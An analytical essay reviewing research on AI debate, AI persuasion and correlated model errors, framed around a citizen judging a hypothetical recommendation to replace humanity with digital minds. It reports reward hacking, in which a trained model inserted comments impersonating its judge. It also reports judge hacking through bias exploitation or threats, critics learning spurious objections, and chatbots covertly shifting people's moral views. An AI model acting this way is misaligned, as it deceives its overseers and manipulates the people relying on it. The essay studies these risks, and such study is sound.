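Judging a debate takes time, so a citizen might ask her personal advisor to watch it and vote as she would. Both studies tested AI judges, with and without assigned beliefs, and got very different results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after a debate. The AI rows for Carro and colleagues cover five models from large AI companies.

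| Judge | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.1 | 57.6 |
| AI with no assigned beliefs | 69.8 to 70.7 | 79.0 to 96.0 |
| AI with assigned beliefs | 77.3 to 78.5 | 50.8 to 60.9 |

Rahman and colleagues gave their AI judges the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants. These judges scored 78.5 percent when the debaters also had these details and 77.3 percent when they didn't. Both scores were higher than those of human judges and ordinary AI judges. This looks promising for an AI advisor that has detailed information about its user.

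But the AI judges were not very good at matching individual people's verdicts. An AI judge agreed with its human counterpart about a debated claim 66.1 percent of the time with a persona and 67.9 percent without one. Two judges as accurate as these, but otherwise unrelated, would agree about 61 percent of the time simply because both are often right. So the personas made the verdicts more accurate without making them much more like the person's own, and a citizen who delegated her vote to such a judge might get accurate verdicts that did not represent her views.

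Carro and colleagues assigned half of their AI judges the wrong general belief and told them to answer from that perspective unless the debate gave them strong enough reasons to revise it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with the wrong belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent during the debate, while people who really held wrong beliefs improved by 24 points. The result depended on the model, as Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Some judges may also have been playing a part instead of failing to learn, since they were told both to answer from the assigned belief and to be open to revising it.

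Even with no assigned belief, the weaker AI judges gained little from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this drop narrowly missed significance. The three small open-source models all got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably scored well mainly because they already knew the facts, which would be little help with the critical level.

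The two sets of results are hard to compare because each belief assigned in the later study favored one answer, which was right for half of the judges and wrong for the other half, whereas the COVID-19 personas were loose mixtures of traits and opinions. Still, the results point to a difficulty for any advisor that judges on its user's behalf. A citizen who thinks lives barely worth living should count for little wants her advisor to keep that value throughout the debate, but if she wrongly thinks the report contains a plan for the people alive today, she wants it to drop that belief at once. Neither study shows that an AI judge can distinguish a user's values from her factual mistakes.

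### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. One AI system solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether it was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to reveal.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model combinations tested, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. This was mostly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. One of these judges worked through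 the problem itself in 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31 percent with a critic present.

Later exchanges rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. If the same were true of people, a government could give every citizen the report on World B with one good independent critique, which would be far cheaper than a long debate. The critique could mention the zero critical level in one sentence.

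Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend beyond problems whose answers a computer can check. In a programming debate, a critic can often settle the matter with one example that breaks the code, but a critic of World B has no equivalent because a defender could fairly reply that a positive critical level also has unwelcome implications. A citizen who saw only the opening statements would miss that reply.

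The finding about checking seems more likely to apply to people. A citizen can use a calculator to check the claim that World A wins above a critical level of about 1.92. If she only notes that the critic disagrees with the report, she has two conflicting AI opinions and no better way to choose between them.

### What 57.6 percent means for a single irreversible decision

In the experiment, 57.6 percent of the 92 people who watched a debate finished with the right answer, and the other 39 people were wrong. A method with that accuracy is useful to someone who makes thousands of small decisions, because the extra successes add up, but a citizen deciding whether humanity should be replaced gets only one attempt.

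Suppose her verdict on World B were as reliable as theirs, whichever way she decided, and the system behind the recommendation had a good enough record to make it 90 percent likely to be right before the debate. Her rejection would lower that chance only to about 87 percent, and her approval would raise it to about 92 percent. One such verdict is very weak evidence either way. Nobody could justify a figure as high as 90 percent on a moral question, because there is no record of right answers to check against.

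Whether she should approve the recommendation depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If she had no prior reason to trust or distrust it, and a 57.6 percent chance of being right, approving it would make sense only if a wrong approval would do less than 1.36 times as much harm as a right approval would do good. At the 65.3 percent that weighted voting achieved, the limit would be about 1.9. Among people who reported confidence of 85 or more after a debate, 75 percent were right, which raises the limit to 3. Someone who thinks wrongly ending humanity would do ten times as much harm as rightly choosing World B would do good should want to be at least 91 percent sure before approving.

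Even if 10 trillion worthwhile lives depend on choosing World B, as its supporters would argue, the government loses only time by sending the recommendation back for more work. It can still choose World B later, but once it has done so it can't bring humanity back. As long as people judge debates this poorly, a verdict after one debate is a much better reason to keep investigating than to go ahead.

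More judges would help, but only to a limited extent, because people who watch the same debate don't make independent mistakes. If they did, and each person were right 57.6 percent of the time, a majority vote among about 115 people would be right 95 percent of the time, and a national referendum would almost never fail. But suppose that on 60 percent of questions, 76 percent of viewers reach the right answer, while on the other 40 percent the false side is so convincing that only 30 percent do. The average is still 57.6 percent, but even a very large electorate would get four questions in ten wrong. Voters couldn't identify those questions from the margin, since both kinds would produce a clear majority.

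Judges can score higher than this figure. Participants read six short statements about an unfamiliar subject, and a panel with several days and the chance to ask questions might do much better. Judges scored 70.1 percent in the COVID-19 study, and Rahman and colleagues report that non-experts in a study by Khan and colleagues scored up to 88 percent on hard reading questions. However, the answers to those questions were in a text that the debaters could quote.

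### Debates about moral questions

No published experiment appears to measure how well people judge AI debates about moral questions. Carro and colleagues write that debate experiments mostly use questions with known answers, because researchers can't otherwise tell whether a judge's change of mind is an improvement. The one exception they cite used subjective questions to measure how persuasive the debaters were. They think this is an important direction and plan to pursue it in a separate paper.

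The closest evidence comes from conversations with a single chatbot. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot told to shift their judgements and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, with standardised effects between about 0.7 and 1.6. Two weeks later the effects were larger, between about 1.0 and 2.1. The neutral chatbot didn't change people's judgements. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing, and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them.

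The sample was small, and the shifts didn't extend to how severely people wanted to punish anyone. Still, the result resembles what consultancy did to people's factual beliefs, in that one AI system moved them in whatever direction it argued. An opposing AI might have reduced the shifts on moral questions, as it seems to have done on factual ones, but this is only a reasonable guess because the experiment didn't include one.

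The debate studies support using debate on the factual parts of a moral report. A debate could help citizens judge whether the estimate of the digital minds' welfare is sound, or whether the inquiry considered a third world. It would probably protect them better than a single advisor assigned to argue one side, particularly if they began with the right answer. None of the studies shows that a debate would improve anyone's view of the critical level, and it isn't clear what would count as an improvement on that question.

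Researchers could still learn a good deal by testing the parts of a moral debate that have right answers. They could give people the report on the two worlds, followed by either a debate, a consultancy or extra reading time, and then give everyone the test of understanding. Participants could pass the test whatever they thought of World B. If debate raised scores more than the alternatives did, that would be direct evidence that debate helps people understand a moral conclusion, even without agreement on whether the conclusion is true.

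## Telling a sound argument from a persuasive one

A citizen could understand exactly what the argument over World B depends on and still reach her verdict because an AI system presented its case well. An advisor that can find the consideration that would help her notice the zero critical level can also find one that would make her stop worrying about it. Both tasks require knowing what she already believes, choosing an example she will find striking, and anticipating her doubts.

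Suppose the debater for World B describes a single digital mind, gives her a name and a love of music, and asks the judge whether it would be better if she had never lived. The judge may be moved because she has noticed something about mildly good lives that the figures did not show, or because the character is charming. If the reason is charm, an equally charming grandmother in World A would have moved the judge just as far the other way. The judge may not be able to tell which has happened, because the two can feel much the same.

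On factual questions, later events often show whether a persuasive argument was sound. A man who lets a salesman talk him into an unreliable car finds out when it breaks down, and he warns his friends. If a government were persuaded to choose World B, no such event would show whether the argument was sound. The digital minds might say they were glad to exist, but a supporter of a critical level of 5 would expect that too, because a life at 2 is mildly good for whoever lives it. The persuader would never get a record of mistakes, and the people it had convinced would judge its arguments by their new values.

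### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with unusually persuasive people. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the person whether her partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

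The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and half of those in the third experiment had held about 10,000 or more canvassing conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

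| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's further advantage (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 canvassers, policy | 6.9 points | 5.9 points (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 18 canvassers, donations | 6.6 pence | 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) |

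AI increased the money raised by 21.3 pence over the control group, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. This is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. But the canvassers' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the difference. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

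Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

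People may still have been moved by reasons, since someone who hears 37 relevant facts may have better grounds for changing her mind than someone who hears 12. The findings on accuracy are more worrying, because inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with people feeling they had learned a lot. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

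These are correlations from paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers. An argument about the critical level in population ethics contains few checkable facts, so AI might have less of an advantage there. But a citizen who can't spot a false statistic about immigration is unlikely to do better at spotting a subtle mistake in such an argument.

### Presentation in a debate

An opponent could point out such mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for holding a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough protection. In the study, 369 people each read a debate between AI systems about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. The rewritten side might be long-winded, use professional-sounding jargon,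 commit logical fallacies, or keep returning to the first information the participant had received.

Together, the rewrites shifted verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. It may also overstate the effect of a typical attempt, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge. The shift is about as large as the 7-point gain in accuracy that Rahman and colleagues found when people watched debates about COVID-19, so a debater that used these techniques for the wrong side might cancel much of the benefit.

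Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the difference may partly reflect which culprits were easier to identify.

A debater's own answer to the question may also affect how well it argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They put each question to four AI models several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. They treated each model's answer as its belief, though they call this a relatively weak measure. The models then debated each other, arguing both sides of every question, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose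 the winners.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers. But GPT-5-chat, another AI system, compared each model's arguments for the two sides and usually rated those against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. No people judged the debates or the arguments, so the study can't show which would persuade a citizen.

Carro and colleagues take the result on persuasiveness as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge already favoured the same answers as the debaters. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85 percent of the time, whoever was arguing, which suggests that it had firm leanings. If the debaters had learned similar leanings, a model defending its own answer was usually defending the judge's answer too. Likewise, an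 AI system whose training favoured adding up welfare might argue unusually well for World B, but that would not be evidence that totalism is true.

### Judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's biases rather than by being right. As early as 2019, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try to bribe or threaten her. The debater wouldn't need to be able to carry out the threat, as long as the judge believed it could.

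Voudouris, Witte and Akata returned to the problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which covers debates that examine one part of an argument after another. According to Carro and colleagues' summary in their later study of human and AI judges, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and gives a theoretical argument that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

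Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose a judge gets one in ten basic questions wrong. If her mistakes are random, a debater defending a false claim wins one time in ten. But suppose she is always wrong about the same tenth of questions, perhaps those involving very large numbers. A dishonest debater that can steer the argument towards any of ten unrelated questions then has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one she will get wrong, and if it finds one, it is sure to win. Adding two judges with the same weakness would not help. If the three had unrelated weaknesses, a majority would be wrong about only 2.8 percent of questions, and the debater's chance of finding one it could use would fall to about 25 percent.

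AI judges seem to make systematic errors. In 14 of the 20 conditions tested by Elasky and colleagues, at least 70 percent of the judge's mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers, so a debater would gain more often by defending a solution than by attacking one.

Some evidence also suggests that diverse panels judge better. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1 percent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 percent, so discussion tended to correct mistakes instead of spreading them. But none of the debaters had been trained to exploit the panel. A jury of citizens from many moral traditions would be hard to sway with one kind of appeal, though they might all still miss the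 assumption of a zero critical level if none had heard of the alternative.

A debater could learn to trick its judge without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind with difficult mathematics problems. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the reward during training. The researchers rewarded a model when a weaker judge accepted its solutions, and set aside the correct answers to measure how often the judge was fooled. The model soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments, and the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

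The researchers then also trained the model to play a critic, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when it was trained directly on the correct answers. The gain from the critic is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. That would be valuable on a question with no answer key, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

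Debate worked this well only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the weaker judge with spurious objections. The model in that study could already solve most of its easier problems, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

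Both experiments used AI judges and mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question involves values. Redoing the calculation exposes a spurious objection to a proof, but it can't refute a critic's claim that World B is an insult to human dignity.

Citizens and organisers of public debates can still look for signs that an argument persuades through its presentation rather than its reasoning. The evidence for the four checks below is indirect, because it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

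### Have the same system argue the other side

Organisers could divide citizens into three groups at random. An AI system argues for World B to one group and against it to another, and the third hears neither argument. Suppose support for World B is 50 percent in the third group, 65 percent among those who heard the case for it, and 35 percent among those who heard the case against. The system moved people equally far in both directions, so a citizen's agreement after talking to it would be very weak evidence of which side had the better reasons.

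Something like this happened when judges in Rahman and colleagues' study questioned a single AI consultant, which moved them roughly as far from the truth as towards it. The pull was nearly equal even though one side was right, so finding equal pull with this check doesn't show that the two sides have equally good reasons.

Unequal pull is no easier to interpret. If the system moved people further towards World B, the case for World B might be stronger, or the system might argue better for the answer its training favoured, as the models did in front of an AI judge. Repeating the exercise with a second system from another developer would help to tell these explanations apart. A single citizen can't run the check properly on herself, because the first conversation will have influenced her before she starts the second. She can still ask for the opposite case and notice whether she finds it as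 convincing.

### Plant a flaw

Before a panel judges the real report, organisers could give it practice reports with planted mistakes. One might say that the two worlds are equally good at a critical level of 19.2 when the true figure is about 1.92. Another might use "a life worth living" to mean an excellent life in one paragraph and a barely good one in the next. Some reports should contain no planted mistakes, so that organisers can count false alarms. Organisers should explain every mistake to the panel afterwards.

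The results would show how much confidence to place in the real report when the panel finds no flaws in it. Suppose the report has an even chance of containing a flaw of this kind. If the panel catches 30 percent of planted flaws and then finds no flaw in the report, that chance falls only to about 41 percent. If the panel catches 90 percent, it falls to about 9 percent.

The study by Liu and colleagues gives reason to expect low scores. After judging the detective stories, only 30 percent of participants could say which side had used a biased style, and only 11 percent could name the technique. Those who identified the side were less likely than other participants to have chosen it (48 against 63 percent), though they may simply have been more careful readers.

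Organisers should also check whether pointing out a flaw changes the verdict, because a judge can hear about a mistake and ignore it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems in which an AI judge reached the wrong verdict. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

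The check covers only mistakes the organisers know how to make, so it can't show that a panel would find an error too subtle for any of them. A panel that expects planted flaws will also probably read more suspiciously than usual. And a zero critical level isn't a flaw in the same sense, since totalists accept it. Organisers could instead plant a hidden premise by giving half the panel a report that assumes a level of 0 without stating it and recommends World B, and the other half a report that assumes a level of 5 without stating it and recommends World A. If both halves found their reports convincing and nobody asked about the level, the panel would not be ready to judge the real report.

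### Ask for the argument without rhetoric

A citizen could ask for the case for World B as a short list of premises, with each one labelled as an estimate or a value judgement:

1. World A contains 10 billion lives with a welfare of 80, for a total of 800 billion (estimate).
2. World B contains 10 trillion lives with a welfare of 2, for a total of 20 trillion (estimate).
3. The world with the higher total is better (value judgement).

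In this form, the deciding premise is hard to miss. The evidence for limiting length is fairly good. A limit removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters and, in the mathematics experiments, stopped the critic from overwhelming its judge. The evidence for concentrating on the substance is weaker. Among participants who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. The study didn't test whether telling people to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

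An AI system can do harm even when it is brief. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI shifted people's views about as much as a coached debater did, even when limited to human length and speed. The system also still chooses which premises to list. Asking it to be fair may achieve little if its training rewarded winning. Kenton and colleagues told some of their critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but by the end of training these critics attacked solutions in the same way as critics told to argue against the solutions. It would be safer if another system or a human editor wrote the list of premises and both debaters said whether it was accurate.

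In ethics, some of what looks like rhetoric is also evidence. Imagining a child whose life would have a welfare of 1.5 is a way to test a critical level of 2, and without examples the citizen would have only a formula to judge. She could read the bare argument first and then the examples, at least one chosen by each side.

### Wait before deciding

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after their policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A citizen who voted on World B several months after the debate might therefore be much less influenced by it than one who voted the same evening.

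But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so someone who returns to their original verdict hasn't necessarily reached a better one. A short delay may not even weaken the AI's influence. In the small experiment in which a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, the shifts were larger after two weeks than on the day of the conversation.

Making judges wait during a debate could also help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the study of reading tests by Julian Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the mistakes in debates involved a judge who had stopped after one round. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after any large change in their opinion, so that the other side can answer whatever had just changed the judge's mind. They don't report testing this.

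A citizen could combine the two kinds of waiting by hearing one more reply after changing her mind, writing down her verdict and main reason, and rereading the note a month later without AI help. If the reason now looked weak but she still felt sure of the verdict, the argument's presentation might have persuaded her, although she might also be relying on a sound intuition she could not put into words.

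## Whether the tools reduce the need for trust or move it

The citizen knows about the critical level only because an AI system mentioned it. She can check the arithmetic with a calculator, but she can't check whether the system left out something more important, however carefully she rereads her note. If she knew enough to check that, she would hardly have needed the system's help.

### The regress objection

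She can't judge the inquiry behind World B herself, because it is too long for her to read, she doesn't know the field, and there is no agreed test of moral truth. An advisor that could find every serious flaw in the inquiry would have to be about as good at moral philosophy as the system that conducted it, so she would have the same trouble judging the advisor. She could ask another AI system to assess the advisor, but then she would need a reason to trust that system. Eventually she must either trust some system without a reason or accept a circle of systems that endorse each other.

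Debate has the same problem. The judge has to trust that the debaters are about equally able, that both are trying to win, and that whoever framed the question offered the right options. If she lets an AI system judge in her place, she has to trust that system too.

The tools could even leave a citizen worse off. Without an advisor, she at least knows that she hasn't checked the report. After an hour of good questions, she will probably feel that she has, even if the advisor missed the main flaw. A government could then cite a million such conversations as proof that the public had examined its plan.

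The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces this difficulty to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, sets out two ways to choose between experts who disagree. A person can try to settle the issue herself, which is unpromising because the experts know far more than she does, or she can try to judge how reliable they are. According to the regress objection, she can do neither with AI and moral questions.

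### Why one good critic might be enough

The best reply is that contesting a conclusion takes much less trust than deferring to it. A citizen who defers to an AI system about World B has to believe that the system is right, while one who uses an advisor only needs it to bring up the deciding premise, which she can then examine herself. Four of her five advisors could be dishonest or incompetent, as long as the fifth mentions the critical level and she sees why it matters.

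Goldman calls a statement esoteric for someone who cannot tell for herself whether it is true, and exoteric for someone who can. An esoteric statement can become exoteric. Before her conversation with the advisor, the citizen could not have known that the report set the critical level at zero. Afterwards she can confirm it by looking at how the report adds up welfare.

The reply is less convincing when a flaw is hard to see even after someone points it out. Suppose one advisor says that a step deep in the inquiry is invalid and four say it is fine. The citizen can't automatically side with the critic, because critics sometimes object to correct steps. If each of five advisors wrongly objects to 20 percent of sound reports, and their mistakes are independent, about 67 percent of sound reports will receive at least one wrong objection.

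*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. At least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4 percent of the legal questions, but the best single model was right on only 90.5 percent, and a majority vote of all 15 on 84.3 percent. So on about 14 percent of the questions, the majority was wrong even though at least one model was right. A citizen who hears a critic's reasons is better placed than one who can only count votes, provided the critic's point is easy to confirm.

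### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Some of these are much less useful when the experts are two AI systems that disagree about World B.

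An argument can persuade a novice directly, if she can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion, or indirectly, through how the experts perform in debate. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every point a rival makes and the rival answers none in return, the novice may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. He is far more cautious about quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. The indirect evidence is worth very little with AI systems, because a language model can instantly produce a fluent answer to almost any point on either side.

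The direct evidence may be more reliable in ethics than Goldman expected it to be in other fields. Once the advisor has narrowed the dispute to whether a mildly good life makes the world better, a specialist still knows many more arguments than the citizen, but has made no observation that settles the question.

The support that other experts' agreement gives a claim can be calculated, and it depends on how the experts' mistakes are related. Suppose an AI system endorses 80 percent of true moral claims and 20 percent of false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, so a claim with a 50 percent probability of being true rises to 80 percent. A second system, equally good and with unrelated mistakes, multiplies the odds by 4 again and raises the probability to about 94 percent. If a company instead built the second system from the first, and it repeats the first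 system's endorsements 90 percent of the time whether they are true or false, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, and the probability stays at 80 percent. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector", and adding a thousand more of them would not change the probability.

The second system's agreement counts as evidence only if that system is more likely to reject a claim the first system accepted when the claim is false than when it is true. Goldman describes two ways a second expert could meet this condition. The expert might reach the conclusion independently, or might read the first expert's reasons critically and look for objections the first never considered.

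Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that agreement from a source that isn't independent can sometimes count, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Cases where a careful person has chosen which expert to follow seem to support him. Her choice is some evidence that the expert is reliable, even if she repeats everything he says. Similarly, if a government built its advisor on a rival company's model after long testing, its choice would be some evidence that the model is reliable in general, but hardly any evidence about the critical level.

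Citizens who rely on appraisals and credentials must still trust the people who issue them. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that established experts agree with the graduate on the basics of the field. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and outside evaluators' reports, which are only as good as the evaluators' grasp of moral reasoning.

Interests are easier for a citizen to look into. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A citizen can similarly ask who built her advisor and who pays for it. However, Goldman warns that novices have great trouble detecting a bias that affects a whole field, and every large AI company might gain if the public thinks highly of digital minds. Training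 can also give an AI system a bias that nobody intended and no financial disclosure would reveal.

Goldman thinks past records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true therefore earns the trust of people who know no astronomy. No observation will show whether a claim about the critical level is right, so no one can build that kind of record on it.

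An advisor can still build a track record on what Goldman calls the secondary questions in a field, which are about what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers think of them. The primary questions are the ones those researchers are trying to answer. Goldman allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who knows only the secondary questions. Whether World B is better than World A is a primary question. Secondary questions include whether anyone has defended critical levels above zero and what that view implies about a child with a welfare of 1.5. Philosophers can check an AI system's answers to these secondary questions.

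This partly answers the regress. A citizen who defers to an AI system about World B needs it to be an expert in the strong sense, and none of Goldman's five sources would establish that. If she only wants help contesting the recommendation, an expert in the weak sense is mostly enough. She still has to trust that the advisor hasn't left anything out, which is a reason to consult several.

### Five advisors and a shared blind spot

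Suppose a report contains a serious flaw and each of five advisors has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. The citizen could then be almost certain that at least one of them would warn her.

Now suppose the advisors have a shared blind spot, meaning an error that they all miss because of a common origin, such as the same training data. Let this account for half of each advisor's misses. In 10 percent of cases the flaw falls in the blind spot and nobody sees it. In the other 90 percent each advisor misses it independently about 11 percent of the time, which keeps the individual rate at 20 percent. The chance that all five miss the flaw is then

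0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.10

or 10 percent, more than 300 times as high as before. Nearly all of this comes from the blind spot, so adding another 95 advisors with the same blind spot would not help. Two advisors with unrelated mistakes would do better than all hundred, since both would miss the flaw only 4 percent of the time.

| Share of each advisor's misses that comes from the blind spot | Chance that all five miss the flaw |
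|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 2% |
| Half | 10% |
| All | 20% |

Even if the advisors share only a tenth of their misses, the risk that all five miss a flaw is about 60 times as high as with no overlap. Overlap also changes what the citizen should conclude when no advisor objects. Suppose the report has an even chance of containing such a flaw before anyone checks it, and advisors never raise false alarms. If one advisor finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17 percent. If five advisors with unrelated mistakes find nothing, it falls to about 0.03 percent. But if half of each advisor's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, it falls only to about 9 percent when all five find nothing.

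Current AI systems probably don't overlook the zero critical level, because philosophers have written a good deal about critical-level views and the systems have learned from those texts. The greater danger is a premise that hardly anyone has thought to question, which makes it hard to give an example.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how much the mistakes of different models overlap, mostly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and different questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared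 with about 13 percent by chance.

Some of this overlap may not be specific to AI, because a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. In the smaller set, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points. A citizen who used the best model from each of five companies might therefore get less variety than she expected.

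Other researchers have estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth:

- According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and no way of weighting their votes could recover more.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) put 17 models that interpret images, from eight model families, at between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.
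- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, since it counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones.

By a similar calculation, the five advisors with the half-shared blind spot are equivalent to about 1.8 independent advisors, so that example roughly matches the evidence.

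The overlap also appears in forecasting. In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 forecasting questions about events that had already happened. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defines an error as the gap between the forecast and what happened, so an event that surprised everyone raises the correlation even if the forecasters reasoned separately.

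Adding more models can't fully make up for correlated mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the error rate of a majority vote stops falling at a level set by the correlation. If each model is wrong 20 percent of the time and the hidden scores that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the majority of an unlimited number of models would still be wrong about 12 percent of the time.

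Some of the evidence is more hopeful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that committees of different models kept the correlation low enough for voting to help. The Colombian law results are also better for contestation than for voting, because all 15 models failed together on only 1.6 percent of the questions. That is far more than independent mistakes would produce, but far less than the 10 percent in the example of the five advisors. For a citizen who needs only one critic to speak up, that 1.6 percent matters more than the majority's poor performance.

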